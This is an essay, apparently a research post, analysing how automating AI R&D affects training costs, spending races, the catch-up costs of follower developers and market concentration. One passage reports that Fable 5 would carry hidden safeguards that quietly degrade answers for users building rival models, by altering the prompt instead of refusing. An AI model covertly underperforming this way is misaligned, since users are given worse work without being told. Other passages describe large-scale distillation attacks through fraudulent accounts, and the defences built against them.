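The larger savings in the cost table require a developer to use several times as much labour productively. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that standard models overstate how easy this is. Two teams that make the same discovery contribute no more than one would. Some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and copies of one model share its biases, so they may all pursue the same ideas. Agents can share code and logs instantly, which should make them easier to coordinate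 than people, but a project can still use only a limited number at any given time. A developer near that limit could not reach the 56% in the table just by using 5.6 times as much labour.

The price of compute may also rise. Epoch AI has argued that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute takes about a year longer to obtain, because the developer has to wait for new data centres and eventually new chip factories. Anthropic has already blamed expensive short-term computing for a lower profit margin. At *s* = 0, a 30% rise in the price of compute would cancel the entire saving from making labour 90% cheaper. At *s* = 1, the same rise would leave research costing 68% of its old level instead of 56%.

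Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed, and say the main uncertainty is whether experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier training runs. METR's July note likewise does not find the evidence for any single bottleneck overwhelming. An elasticity between 0.5 and 1 seems a reasonable working range for estimating cost. Zero would mean that extra research labour could not replace any experiments, and values near 2 would require implausibly large cuts in compute. Within that range, a 90% fall in the price of labour would reduce research cost by 31% to 44%, not counting any rise in the price of compute.

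### Making the training run itself cheaper

Agents can also lower a model's cost by finding better training methods. A threefold efficiency gain would save $53 million on the $80 million final run, or about 5% of the model's total cost.

The same gain can also shrink the experiments. A developer that tests ideas at 1% of the size of its final run needs smaller tests when the final run gets smaller. If all $800 million of R&D compute in the example shrank in proportion, it would fall to $267 million. This avoids the floors in the cost table because research needs less compute, but only if the developer aims for the same capability instead of a better model.

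Estimates of the factor gained each year vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of 3 for pre-training and of 3.5 and 10 for the whole training process. Another study finds a factor of 2.5 for pre-training at frontier scale but only 1.5 at small scale. A factor of 2.5 would reduce the $800 million of compute to $320 million in a year, and a factor of 10 would reduce it to $80 million.

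Most of that decline would happen without further automation. Ball guessed that further automation might raise the yearly gain by a fifth or double it. If the gain starts at a factor of 3, raising it by a fifth to 3.6 would bring the compute bill after one year to $222 million instead of $267 million, a saving of 4% of the model's original cost. Doubling the gain to 6 would bring the bill to $133 million, a saving of 12%. After three years, the model would be cheap either way, taking about $30 million of compute at the old rate and $4 million at the doubled rate.

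Better methods also cost money to find. In Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration, research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both grown about threefold a year. If that relationship holds, a developer has to triple its research effort every year to keep efficiency tripling. Cheaper labour helps to pay for this growth, but only for a few months. When research costs fall to 78% of their old level, the same budget buys 29% more research, which covers less than three months of growth at that rate. At 56%, it buys 78% more, enough for about six months.

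Chan and colleagues cite higher estimates of what research effort achieves, with central values from 1.2 to 1.9, compared with the 1 implied by the rough calibration. At 1.9, research effort would need to grow only about 1.8-fold a year, and the 29% would cover about five months of that growth.

If the price of labour keeps falling, each further cut saves less when the elasticity is below 1. At *s* = 0.5, the first 90% cut lowers research cost to 69% of its original level. A second 90% cut, which leaves labour at 1% of its original price, lowers research cost only to 60%.

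## Whether total spending falls

Even if automation makes research a third cheaper, a developer may not spend any less, because it can put the saving into a stronger model. The third premise of the optimistic case is that developers keep at least part of the saving. Spending on frontier training has risen quickly for years, even though methods and chips have also improved quickly.

### Current rates of growth

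Most of the rates in this table come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. The rate for methods is based on the estimates of yearly efficiency gains in the previous section.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train frontier language models | 5 times | Since 2020 |
| Cost of training them | 3.5 times | Current trend |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49 times | Since 2023 |
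| Efficiency of training methods | About 3 times (estimates run from 2.5 to 10) | Varies by study |
| Best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | 14 points | Since September 2024 |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times | Since 2024 |

Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4 to 6 for the growth in training compute. The rates for compute, chips and cost are fairly consistent. If a developer uses five times the compute and each dollar buys 1.49 times the chip performance, its spending rises about 3.4 times, close to the reported 3.5. Epoch AI attributes most of the growth in training compute since 2010 to higher spending and a smaller share to better hardware.

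Costs also rise by another measure, though more slowly. Poleg charts a tenfold rise in the cost of the most expensive training run from GPT-4 in March 2023 to July 2026, which is about a doubling each year. The chart includes only runs for which Epoch AI has published a cost, so it may be missing some expensive recent ones.

Analysts combine compute and methods into one measure, effective compute, which is the amount of computing a run would have needed with the old methods to get the same result. If compute grows fivefold in a year and methods become three times as efficient, effective compute grows 15-fold.

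### The falling price of using a model

Meanwhile, the price customers pay for a fixed level of AI performance fell by about 47% a quarter over three years, or roughly 13-fold a year, according to a study by David Roodman and Luke Emberson that Stewart (2026) summarises in *The Epoch Brief*. That is four times as fast as the fall in the cost of DNA sequencing and 18 times as fast as the fall for lithium batteries.

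Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an earlier, rougher estimate of 5-fold to 10-fold a year. For example, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on a hard mathematics benchmark in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months.

These are prices for running a finished model, and they can fall while the cost of producing models rises. They fall partly because developers distil large models into small ones that are cheaper to run. Customers pay less, but the developer has paid for two training runs. Epoch AI also cautions that distilled models do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the price of equally useful work may be falling more slowly than these prices.

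### When better methods lower the bill

The change in what a developer spends on compute from one model to the next is

growth in spending = growth in effective compute ÷ (gain from methods × gain from hardware)

The values below are invented. The last model took $1 billion of compute, and hardware improves 1.4 times before the next one.

| Effective compute for the next model | Gain from methods | Cost of the next model's compute |
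|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3 times | $2.4 billion |
| 10 times | 6 times | $1.2 billion |
| 15 times | 6 times | $1.8 billion |
| 20 times | 6 times | $2.4 billion |
| 30 times | 6 times | $3.6 billion |

If automation doubles the gain from methods and the developer leaves its target at 10 times, the next model costs half what it would have cost. It still costs about 20% more than the current model, because the target grows by more than the combined gain from methods and hardware. If the developer also doubles its target, the next model costs as much as it would have without automation.

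Total spending falls only if effective compute grows more slowly than methods and hardware together improve. At current rates, that limit is about 4.5x a year, and frontier developers are growing their effective compute about 15x a year. Doubling the yearly gain from methods would raise the limit to about 9x.

Effective compute now grows 15-fold a year, and ECI scores rise by 14 points a year. On the rough assumption that every doubling of effective compute adds the same number of points, a developer that held its budget constant would gain about 8 points a year at the present gain from methods, and about 11 if that gain doubled.

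Both figures are probably too high, because methods may not keep improving threefold a year if the research budget stays constant. The conversion is also unstable. Epoch AI estimates progress at only 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Still, a developer that stopped raising its budget would give up less with automation than without it, though it would fall behind rivals that kept raising theirs.

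### The rebound effect

When something becomes cheaper to produce, people usually use more of it, which cancels part of the expected saving. Economists call this the rebound effect. In the invented case, better methods could have saved $1.2 billion. Raising the target from 10 times to 15 times uses up half of that, a rebound of 50%. Raising it to 30 times gives a rebound of 200%, and the developer spends more than if methods had never improved. The economist William Stanley Jevons described such a case in 1865, arguing that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal by making steam power worthwhile for more purposes.

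The size of the rebound depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly purchases respond to price. If a 1% fall in price raises purchases by more than 1%, total spending rises.

At current rates, effective compute becomes about 4.5 times cheaper each year, and frontier developers use about 15 times as much. If the lower price explained all of that growth, the elasticity would be about 1.8, and halving the price would raise spending by about three quarters. But developers also bought more because investors became far more willing to fund AI and customers began paying large sums for it. The true elasticity is therefore probably below 1.8, and it could be below 1. Developers plainly haven't turned past efficiency gains into smaller budgets, but this doesn't show how much of an additional saving they would keep.

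Anthropic's customers spent more on its finished models even after it cut prices. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off the company's revenue growth between the second and third quarters of 2026. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion because customers used the models more. Some of them would have done so without the price cuts, since the models had also improved.

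Computing contracts can make it hard for a developer to cut spending even if it wants to. Some of Anthropic's long-term agreements require it to pay for a minimum amount of capacity whether or not it uses it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). If better methods free a tenth of the chips under such a contract, the bill stays the same. The company can then use those chips to run more experiments at almost no extra cost, or to serve customers, which brings in revenue but doesn't reduce spending.

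### The race incentive

Competition gives developers another reason to spend what they save. In a hypothetical case, automation saves developers A and B $500 million each. Each can keep the money or spend it on a stronger model. If only one spends it, that developer takes customers from the other who are worth $800 million in profit.

| | B keeps the saving | B spends the saving |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the saving** | Each gains $500 million | A loses $300 million, B gains $800 million |
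| **A spends the saving** | A gains $800 million, B loses $300 million | Neither gains or loses |

Firm A does better by spending its savings no matter what firm B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore spend, which raises the standard each must meet. Neither ends up richer, but their customers get better models.

The result depends on how much business moves to the better model. If only $300 million were at stake, each developer would do better to keep its saving. The example also assumes a market of fixed size. If stronger models attract new customers, both developers could profit from spending, which gives them more reason to spend.

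Anthropic's recent results suggest that much business moves between developers as the relative quality of their models changes. Its revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and by 47% in the third. Mowshowitz links the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with those of OpenAI and others, although some people attribute it to seasonal demand.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), Amodei said in December 2025 that too little computing capacity could send Anthropic's customers to competitors, while too much could leave the company without enough revenue to pay for it.

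### What Anthropic plans to build and buy

Anthropic is handing over more and more of its research to its own models, and writes in *When AI builds itself* that this trend, "given enough compute", points to a system that could design and develop its own successor. Mowshowitz interprets the company's share-sale filing to mean that this is its core business plan, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

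In an amendment of 2 November 2026, Anthropic warns that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026). The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports that Anthropic does not think any existing model has reached that threshold (*Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前*, 2026). The company also says it does not intend to let Claude design frontier models entirely on its own without effective human oversight.

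Anthropic is committing to far more computing while it automates its research. Parekh put its commitments at about $800 billion based on the October filing, and the total was $900.9 billion by the amendment of 10 November. Totals vary with what people count. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, arrived at $542 billion to $567 billion from the same October filing. EconoTimes notes that agreements without fixed dollar amounts could add $150 billion to $175 billion to the stated total.

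The payments run until 2045, so the headline figure does not show how much is due in any one year. EconoTimes reports that $451.6 billion is due before the end of 2030, an average of about $106 billion a year from October 2026. By comparison, Anthropic's computing bill for the third quarter of 2026, multiplied by four, is about $39 billion.

Besides producing models, the commitments cover customer demand and Anthropic's own use of Claude, and a few are for things other than computing. But if even a fifth of the $106 billion went to R&D compute, Anthropic would be spending about $21 billion a year on it, five times what it spent in 2025. The company could still cut back somewhat, since about $214 billion of the commitments either include a right to terminate or depend on conditions not yet met.

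A company that expected automation to reduce its total need for computing would have had little reason to sign these contracts. The contracts are weaker evidence about how automation affects the cost of a model, because Anthropic might have bought nearly as much computing just to serve its customers.

### Revenue growth is not a fall in cost

One set of figures seems to point the other way. Parekh calculates that Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing for each dollar of revenue in early 2025, but only 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. Over the year to that quarter, compute costs rose by 300% and revenue by 1,368%.

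Anthropic became much more profitable, but its compute bill still quadrupled. The cost per dollar of revenue fell because revenue grew nearly fifteenfold. If a model costs $1 billion to produce, its developer spends $2 per dollar of revenue when the model earns $500 million and 25 cents when it earns $4 billion. In both cases, a rival using the same methods would still have to spend $1 billion to produce an equally good model.

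Higher revenue also tends to increase spending on the next model, because the developer has more money to invest and can borrow more easily. Higher revenue may therefore explain part of the growth in training budgets that an observer would otherwise attribute to the rebound effect.

The improvement partly reversed in the third quarter, when compute cost 58 cents per dollar of revenue, largely because of the expensive short-term computing. Anthropic paid more for the same chip time, so the increase doesn't mean that its models took more computing to produce. Nolan notes that Anthropic expects to replace this short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity as its own leased infrastructure comes online.

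### When spending would fall

If customers stopped paying more for stronger models, developers would have little reason to raise their targets and could keep what automation saved. Anthropic expects its growth to slow as the market matures, as Parekh notes, but its third-quarter revenue was still 12 times that of a year earlier.

A shortage of funding could force developers to cut their budgets sooner. They commit to paying for computing years before they know how much revenue it will bring in, and according to the filing, Anthropic's ability to meet its commitments depends on growth in customers and revenue. Amodei says the company plans around a pessimistic forecast, near the 10th percentile, to protect itself if demand falls short. But at the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, about twice the $70.7 billion due over the following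 12 months.

A shortage of chips or power would slow the growth of training compute, though it might not reduce spending. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* points out that the compute used in frontier runs can grow faster than the world's supply only by taking a larger share of it. Developers have also increased training compute by running their chips for longer, but neither trend can continue indefinitely. If training compute grew only as fast as chip sales, by a factor of 2.5 a year, spending would still grow by a factor of about 1.7 a year at the current rate of hardware improvement.

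New supply arrives slowly because a one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. But scarcity also raises prices, as Anthropic's short-term contracts show. A developer that can't get more chips may pay more for the ones it has and use automation to get more out of each.

Agreed limits would remove the incentive to race if developers trusted one another to keep to them. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic was urging an industry-wide pause in AI development while it prepared to sell shares. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the company will not slow down on its own. That is consistent with the hypothetical race, in which both developers gain if both hold back, but a developer that holds back alone loses.

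The savings from an agreement would depend on what it limited. If it capped the compute in each training run, the cost of a run would fall only as chips improved, by about a third a year, while better methods kept raising capability. If it capped capability, better methods would also reduce the cost. At current rates, the cost of training a model at the cap would fall by about 78% a year. If automation doubled the gain from methods, it would fall by about 89% a year.

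## Whether followers gain more than leaders

Leaders that put their savings into stronger models raise the standard for everyone else. Followers can catch up only if their efficiency rises faster than the leaders', or if the leaders slow down. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI applies this condition to every technique that might help a developer that is short of compute: it has to help that developer much more than it helps the leaders. As an equation,

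follower's share of the leader's effective compute = (follower's compute ÷ leader's compute) × (follower's efficiency ÷ leader's efficiency)

A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and equally good methods has a share of 10%. If agents double the efficiency of both developers, the share stays at 10%. If agents triple the follower's efficiency while doubling the leader's, the share rises to 15%. If they raise the follower's efficiency by only 50% while doubling the leader's, the share falls to 7.5%.

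### Inventing, copying and distilling

A follower could become more efficient by inventing better methods. DeepSeek has invented several, including a form of attention that needs less memory and a way to do reinforcement learning with less compute. A shortage of chips gives such companies a strong reason to save compute, and trying a risky idea takes less of it because their training runs are smaller.

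But leaders can test more ideas, and some inventions, such as the transformer, save more compute in larger runs. They also pay researchers more. Epoch AI finds that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power. Scaling laws, reasoning models and the modern transformer-based language model all came from OpenAI or Google. Epoch AI's conclusion that leaders probably innovate faster seems reasonable, although famous inventions are weak evidence about the many small gains that companies don't disclose.

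Copying is cheaper than inventing. Researchers change jobs and talk to one another, and knowing that something works is often enough to make others try it. After Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, using very little public information. On one measure of accuracy, the team's version scored 80% and the original 90%.

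DeepSeek-R1 is a more relevant example. Epoch AI's rough guess is that OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, took ten times as much compute to train as R1. Raschka (2026) finds in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that R1 came out 130 days after the first proprietary model with a matching score. If better training methods cut the compute needed threefold a year, 130 days of ordinary progress would cut it by a factor of about 1.5, leaving a factor of nearly 7 to explain. Copied ideas, distillation and the easy improvements that often follow a new technique could all have contributed, though the guess about o1 could also be far off.

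Epoch AI doubts that copying can close a tenfold gap. A follower that understood a new method on the day of its release might still need three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept advancing. Leaders can also copy followers, especially when followers publish their models. Copying may reduce the need for experiments but does not remove it, and experiments still take most of the R&D compute at MiniMax and Z.ai. Final runs take about 23% of R&D compute at MiniMax, compared with about 10% at OpenAI. If the leader and follower split their compute this way, a tenfold gap in R&D compute would mean only about a fourfold gap in compute for final runs.

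Distillation is the most promising of the three. The term originally meant training a small model to match all the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model assigns to possible outputs. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that people now use it more loosely, for training on text written by a stronger model. A follower can collect such text with only ordinary access to the teacher.

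Distillation can require only a modest amount of text. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models with 800,000 examples, or about 4 billion tokens. Epoch AI calculates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, assuming 10 million exchanges of 10,000 tokens each. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, that would cost $1 million, less than 1% of MiniMax's yearly spending on R&D compute.

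The savings from distillation are harder to measure. Olmo 3 beat the best other open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training process. People preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini only 56% of the time, though the mini model does much worse on some tests. Epoch AI tentatively infers from such cases that distillation can make a follower's compute several times as effective, enough to narrow a tenfold compute gap but not to close it.

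Small models also lose much more of some abilities than of others. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the smaller model scored 84% on a mathematics test, compared with R1's 97%, but only 34% on a test of graduate-level science, compared with R1's 72%. And a model cannot learn to reason well in many settings from examples alone, so followers still have to pay for reinforcement learning.

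American companies and agencies describe distillation on a very large scale. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Later allegations against Alibaba bring the total to at least 44.8 million, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the think tank SCSP. SCSP stresses that nobody has independently verified the counts.

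*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) says that distillation is the core of six Chinese developers' strategy and that it significantly reduces the time and money they need to train a frontier model. This supports the direction of Epoch AI's conclusion, but the advisory's summary doesn't say how large the saving is, and counts of exchanges don't show this either.

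### What it costs to stay a fixed distance behind

Even without distillation, a follower pays less than the leader because it aims at an older model. Suppose the cost of the frontier training run grows by a factor *g* each year, and the cost of reaching a fixed capability falls by a factor *a*. The frontier run of *L* years ago cost 1/*g*<sup>*L*</sup> of what today's costs. Since then, better methods and chips have divided the cost of repeating it by *a*<sup>*L*</sup>. So

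cost of matching the frontier of *L* years ago = cost of today's frontier run ÷ (*g* × *a*)<sup>*L*</sup>

If *g* and *a* are both 3, matching the frontier of a year ago costs a ninth as much as today's frontier run, and matching that of six months ago costs a third as much. In the earlier worked example, the leader's final run cost $80 million, so a follower six months behind would pay about $27 million for its own. If the follower needed as much R&D compute per dollar of final run as the leader, that compute would cost about $267 million instead of $800 million.

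The formula also works in reverse, giving the lag that a follower can expect from its share of the leader's effective compute:

*L* = log(1 ÷ share) ÷ log(*g* × *a*)

At the growth rates in the previous section, *g* is about 3.5 and *a* about 4.5, so *g* × *a* is about 16. At that rate, a follower with a share of 10% trails by about ten months. If distillation makes its compute four times as effective, its effective share rises to 40% and the lag falls to four months.

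A lag in months can be misleading when progress speeds up. Suppose effective compute grows ninefold a year, which adds 14 points to the leader's ECI score. If progress then becomes twice as fast, a year brings 81-fold growth and 28 points.

| Pace of progress | Lag | Cost of matching, as a share of the frontier run | Capability gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 points a year | 6 months | 33% | 7 points |
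| 28 points a year | 6 months | 11% | 14 points |
| 28 points a year | 3 months | 33% | 7 points |

A follower that can always afford a third of the cost of the frontier run stays 7 points behind in capability, even though its lag falls from six months to three. If it instead stays six months behind, it pays a smaller share of the frontier cost, but the capability gap doubles.

This complicates the most optimistic finding about open-weight models. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. The time open models took to match an era's first closed model halved from each era to the next. Faster copying could explain this, but so could faster progress by everyone, with no change in the capability gap. Leaders had also advanced beyond that first model by the time followers matched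 it.

### How automation helps each side

A follower can rent a leader's model, or download an open-weight one and run it on its own chips, instead of developing its own research agents. Cloutier and colleagues judge that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, two Chinese open-weight models, can do many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. The Athanor experiment used a rented Claude model and matched Alibaba's own version of a small model.

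Published recipes also spread quickly, and agents are good at applying them. The small-scale tests showed that agents gain most where people have not yet adopted the known techniques. That helps newcomers more than it helps the leaders' closest rivals, such as DeepSeek, which already have well-tuned pipelines. Epoch AI's InnovationEval also showed that agents are less reliable at copying a new method that is easy to get wrong.

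A small team can use agents in place of specialists it can't hire, such as people who know how to keep a large cluster running. But if it can hire the people it needs, agents may save it less money than they save a leader. Epoch AI puts junior researchers' pay at $100,000 to $200,000 a year at DeepSeek, compared with about $350,000 at OpenAI and Anthropic. Using agents as heavily as OpenAI's median researcher did in October would cost a follower $600,000 a year at list prices, or three to six junior salaries at DeepSeek's rates. The same tokens would cost OpenAI, at an 80% gross margin, about a third of one of its junior salaries. A follower can avoid list prices by running an open-weight model, but the agents would then use chips it also needs for experiments.

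Leaders also get the best agents first. Mink, in *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage*, points out that leaders' researchers have time to learn how to use a new model before outsiders can try it, and that public release does not immediately erase this head start. Judging by the rise in OpenAI's success rates between March and October, a follower's agents, if seven months behind, might succeed about a third as often as the leader's on four-to-eight-hour tasks.

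More compute makes agents more useful because a developer with ten times the chips can run more of the experiments its agents propose. The developer also builds a larger record of past experiments, which helped agents in the small-scale tests. The largest record in those tests took over a million GPU-hours to produce. A follower could buy that much compute for about $3 million, but records of experiments near frontier scale would cost far more to reproduce.

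Leaders try to keep this knowledge private. METR writes that some of the redactions Anthropic made to avoid helping other developers are hard to describe without revealing what METR agreed to leave out. Anthropic evidently believes that rivals lack useful knowledge as well as chips, although a company has reason to be cautious with any commercial secret.

A leader can restrict how followers use the agents it rents to them. Anthropic's terms already forbid customers to use Claude to develop competing models. Willison quotes Anthropic's announcement that Fable 5 would also have hidden safeguards to enforce this rule. The safeguards would make Fable 5 less effective, for example by altering the prompt, instead of refusing the request or switching to another model. Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic. A follower that relied on such a model could get worse research help without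 knowing it.

Security measures burden leaders more than followers, at least for now. Mink reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in August while it strengthened safeguards, and that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. A follower can avoid that expense by skipping the monitoring, if it accepts the risk.

None of this measures the difference between followers' and leaders' gains. As Mink notes, OpenAI's report on its agents has no controlled comparison with competitors. The best available check is whether followers have fallen further behind since agents took over much of the leaders' research.

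### Where followers stood in late 2026

Raschka measures an open-weight model's lag from the day a public proprietary model first matched its score to the day its weights became public. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) instead fits trends to METR's data on how long a task a model can complete. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses a version of the ECI that covers only cybersecurity. The last column below gives the result of the catch-up formula with *g* × *a* at about 16.

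| Measure | Follower | Lag | Implied cost of matching, as a share of today's frontier run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index, 3 December (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model | 93 days | 50% |
| Same index and date (Raschka) | Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model | 177 days | 26% |
| Task length, September (Mozilla) | Open-weight models | About 4.4 months | 37% |
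| Cybersecurity ECI, October (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | 20% to 25% |

The result depends partly on when the lag is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag grew by a day each day after that. All these lags also probably understate the leaders' true lead, because leaders may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who observes that companies have unreleased models stronger than the public ones.

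Benchmarks may also overstate the abilities of followers' models. Stewart describes an experiment in which Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including data analysis and research design. The leading closed models did best on well-defined tasks, while open-weight models struggled even with those. This matters because automated research consists largely of such work.

Not all open-weight developers are short of compute. Amazon is one of the world's largest cloud companies, yet its model, Ergo, trails the best Chinese one by about three months. Money and chips aren't enough if a company started late or gave the work less priority.

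The gap between American and Chinese models, measured in ECI points, has both narrowed and widened. Reading from a chart, SCSP estimated the gap at about 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 after the release of DeepSeek-R1, and 9 in November 2025. In a later comparison, Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 scored 158, a gap of 5. By 23 October 2026, the leading American models had reached 169, 11 points above Kimi K3. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3's successor 12 days later.

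The public scores show no clear sign that automation has left followers behind, even though METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before. At twice the pace, a follower with the same share of effective compute would stay the same number of points behind, and the gap in the scores has stayed roughly the same. But a few snapshots can't rule out a small change in either direction, and leaders may have gained more with models they have not released. SCSP also cautions that the scores don't distinguish Chinese developers' own progress from what they gained by distillation.

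Mozilla's data look better for followers. The length of task that models can complete doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. Closed models can currently handle tasks 1.74 times as long. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. They may well not continue, since it is easier for followers to advance quickly while repeating what leaders have already done.

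Compute remains the followers' main weakness. Epoch AI found in April that the gap in training compute between American and Chinese models had grown, though not dramatically. It thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years because of export controls and limited Chinese chip production. Stewart reports that six leading Chinese developers together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they have less money to buy chips.

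Smuggling may fill part of the gap. From April 2024 to June 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The difference is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it. It is only about a third of what Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter of 2026, though buying servers and renting them are not quite the same expense.

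If Moonshot has about a tenth of a leader's compute, which is only an assumption, its 93-day lag suggests that it gets about five times as much from each unit of compute as the leader does. That would fit Epoch AI's guess that distillation narrows the gap severalfold. Moonshot might also put a larger share of its compute into final runs, or tune its models more closely to benchmarks.

Some followers, including ByteDance with A-Train, have automated parts of their own pipelines. A-Train's published gains come from fine-tuning small models, so they do not show how much of its frontier research ByteDance now leaves to agents. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents, describes increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output. A follower could automate this distillation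 too by having agents collect, filter and test that output.

### What could change the balance

Followers would lose much of their advantage if leaders could prevent distillation. In the earlier calculation, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute trails by four months if distillation makes that compute four times as effective, and by ten months without distillation. If defences only halved the multiplier, from four to two, the lag would be about seven months, the same as if distillation were unimpeded but the follower had half as much compute.

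Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new defences have cut the data distillers collect from Claude by 90% to 99%. A 90% cut to MiniMax's estimated 100 billion tokens would leave 10 billion, still more than DeepSeek used to distil R1 into smaller models. A 99% cut would leave 1 billion. Since distillers can keep only the most useful examples, the effect on their models may be smaller than the cut in data.

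The defences mainly protect the reasoning that Claude writes before it answers. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports Anthropic's own test of how useful this reasoning is for training another model. A model trained on full records of Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning solved 80.4% of the problems on a programming benchmark, while one trained on summaries solved 71.8%. Summaries therefore make distillation less effective, but the follower still gets a capable model.

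Anthropic also gave up meaningful revenue by turning distillers away, and it warns that distillers can move to models with weaker protection. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, adds that followers can buy other people's conversations with a model, which is harder to stop than direct collection. China has warned that it will take countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models.

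A leader could go further and keep its best model to itself or to selected customers. Followers could then neither use it as a research agent nor distil from it. As research sped up, a three-month delay in release would leave public models further behind the private one. But the leader would lose sales during those months, and a rival that released a similar model could take its customers and give followers a new model to distil from.

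New techniques could help either leaders or followers. Cloutier and colleagues find that the gap moves in cycles, widening when a leader jumps ahead with a new kind of model and narrowing as others work out how to copy it. If automated research produced such jumps more often, leaders would spend more of their time far ahead. Agents that were better at reconstructing a method from limited information would help followers catch up sooner. But many gains from automation may be hard to copy because they are small changes fitted to one company's code and chips, like AlphaEvolve's 1% saving on Gemini.

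Leaders could also choose to slow down. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that Amodei called on the industry in September to improve AI capabilities more slowly. If leaders paused for six months, a follower six months behind could catch up, provided it maintained its own pace without newer models to distil from.

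## Judging the effect on market concentration

A lower catch-up cost doesn't guarantee a less concentrated market, because a follower can match a leader's model and still make few sales. Judging the effect requires defining the market, choosing a measure of concentration, and working out how a change in cost would affect that measure.

### Defining the market

Economists usually define a market by asking what customers would switch to if the price rose slightly. A company that uses AI to find subtle flaws in its software may need the best model and would pay the higher price, so it buys in the market for frontier models. A company that translates product descriptions could switch to many cheaper models.

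The cost of entry differs just as much. *What Open Technology Tells us about the Costs of AI*, an unfinished draft, estimates that the Chinese company Tencent trained a translation model for less than $1 million, and rates its translations as at least as good as those of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The draft's training cost estimates for the largest open models reach $12 million. These figures exclude most research costs, but even several times these amounts would be a tiny fraction of a leading developer's budget. Automation could therefore bring many new firms into translation without adding any at the frontier.

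### Shares and counts

The most common measure of market concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of all firms' squared market shares. Four firms with 25% each give 4 × 25² = 2,500. If one firm has 70% and three have 10% each, the index is 4,900 + 300 = 5,200, because squaring gives large firms extra weight. A monopoly scores 10,000. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market with an HHI above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

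Companies often reach language models through an API, an interface that lets their own software call the model. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimates who receives that spending, and 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, reports the shares for 2026: Anthropic 55%, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. The index is then

55² + 31² + 9² = 3,025 + 961 + 81 = 4,067

and the other 5% of the market can add at most 25 points. A year earlier the shares were 40%, 27% and 21%, which give 2,770, plus at most 144 for everyone else. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would be just as concentrated. That number fell from about 3.5 to about 2.5.

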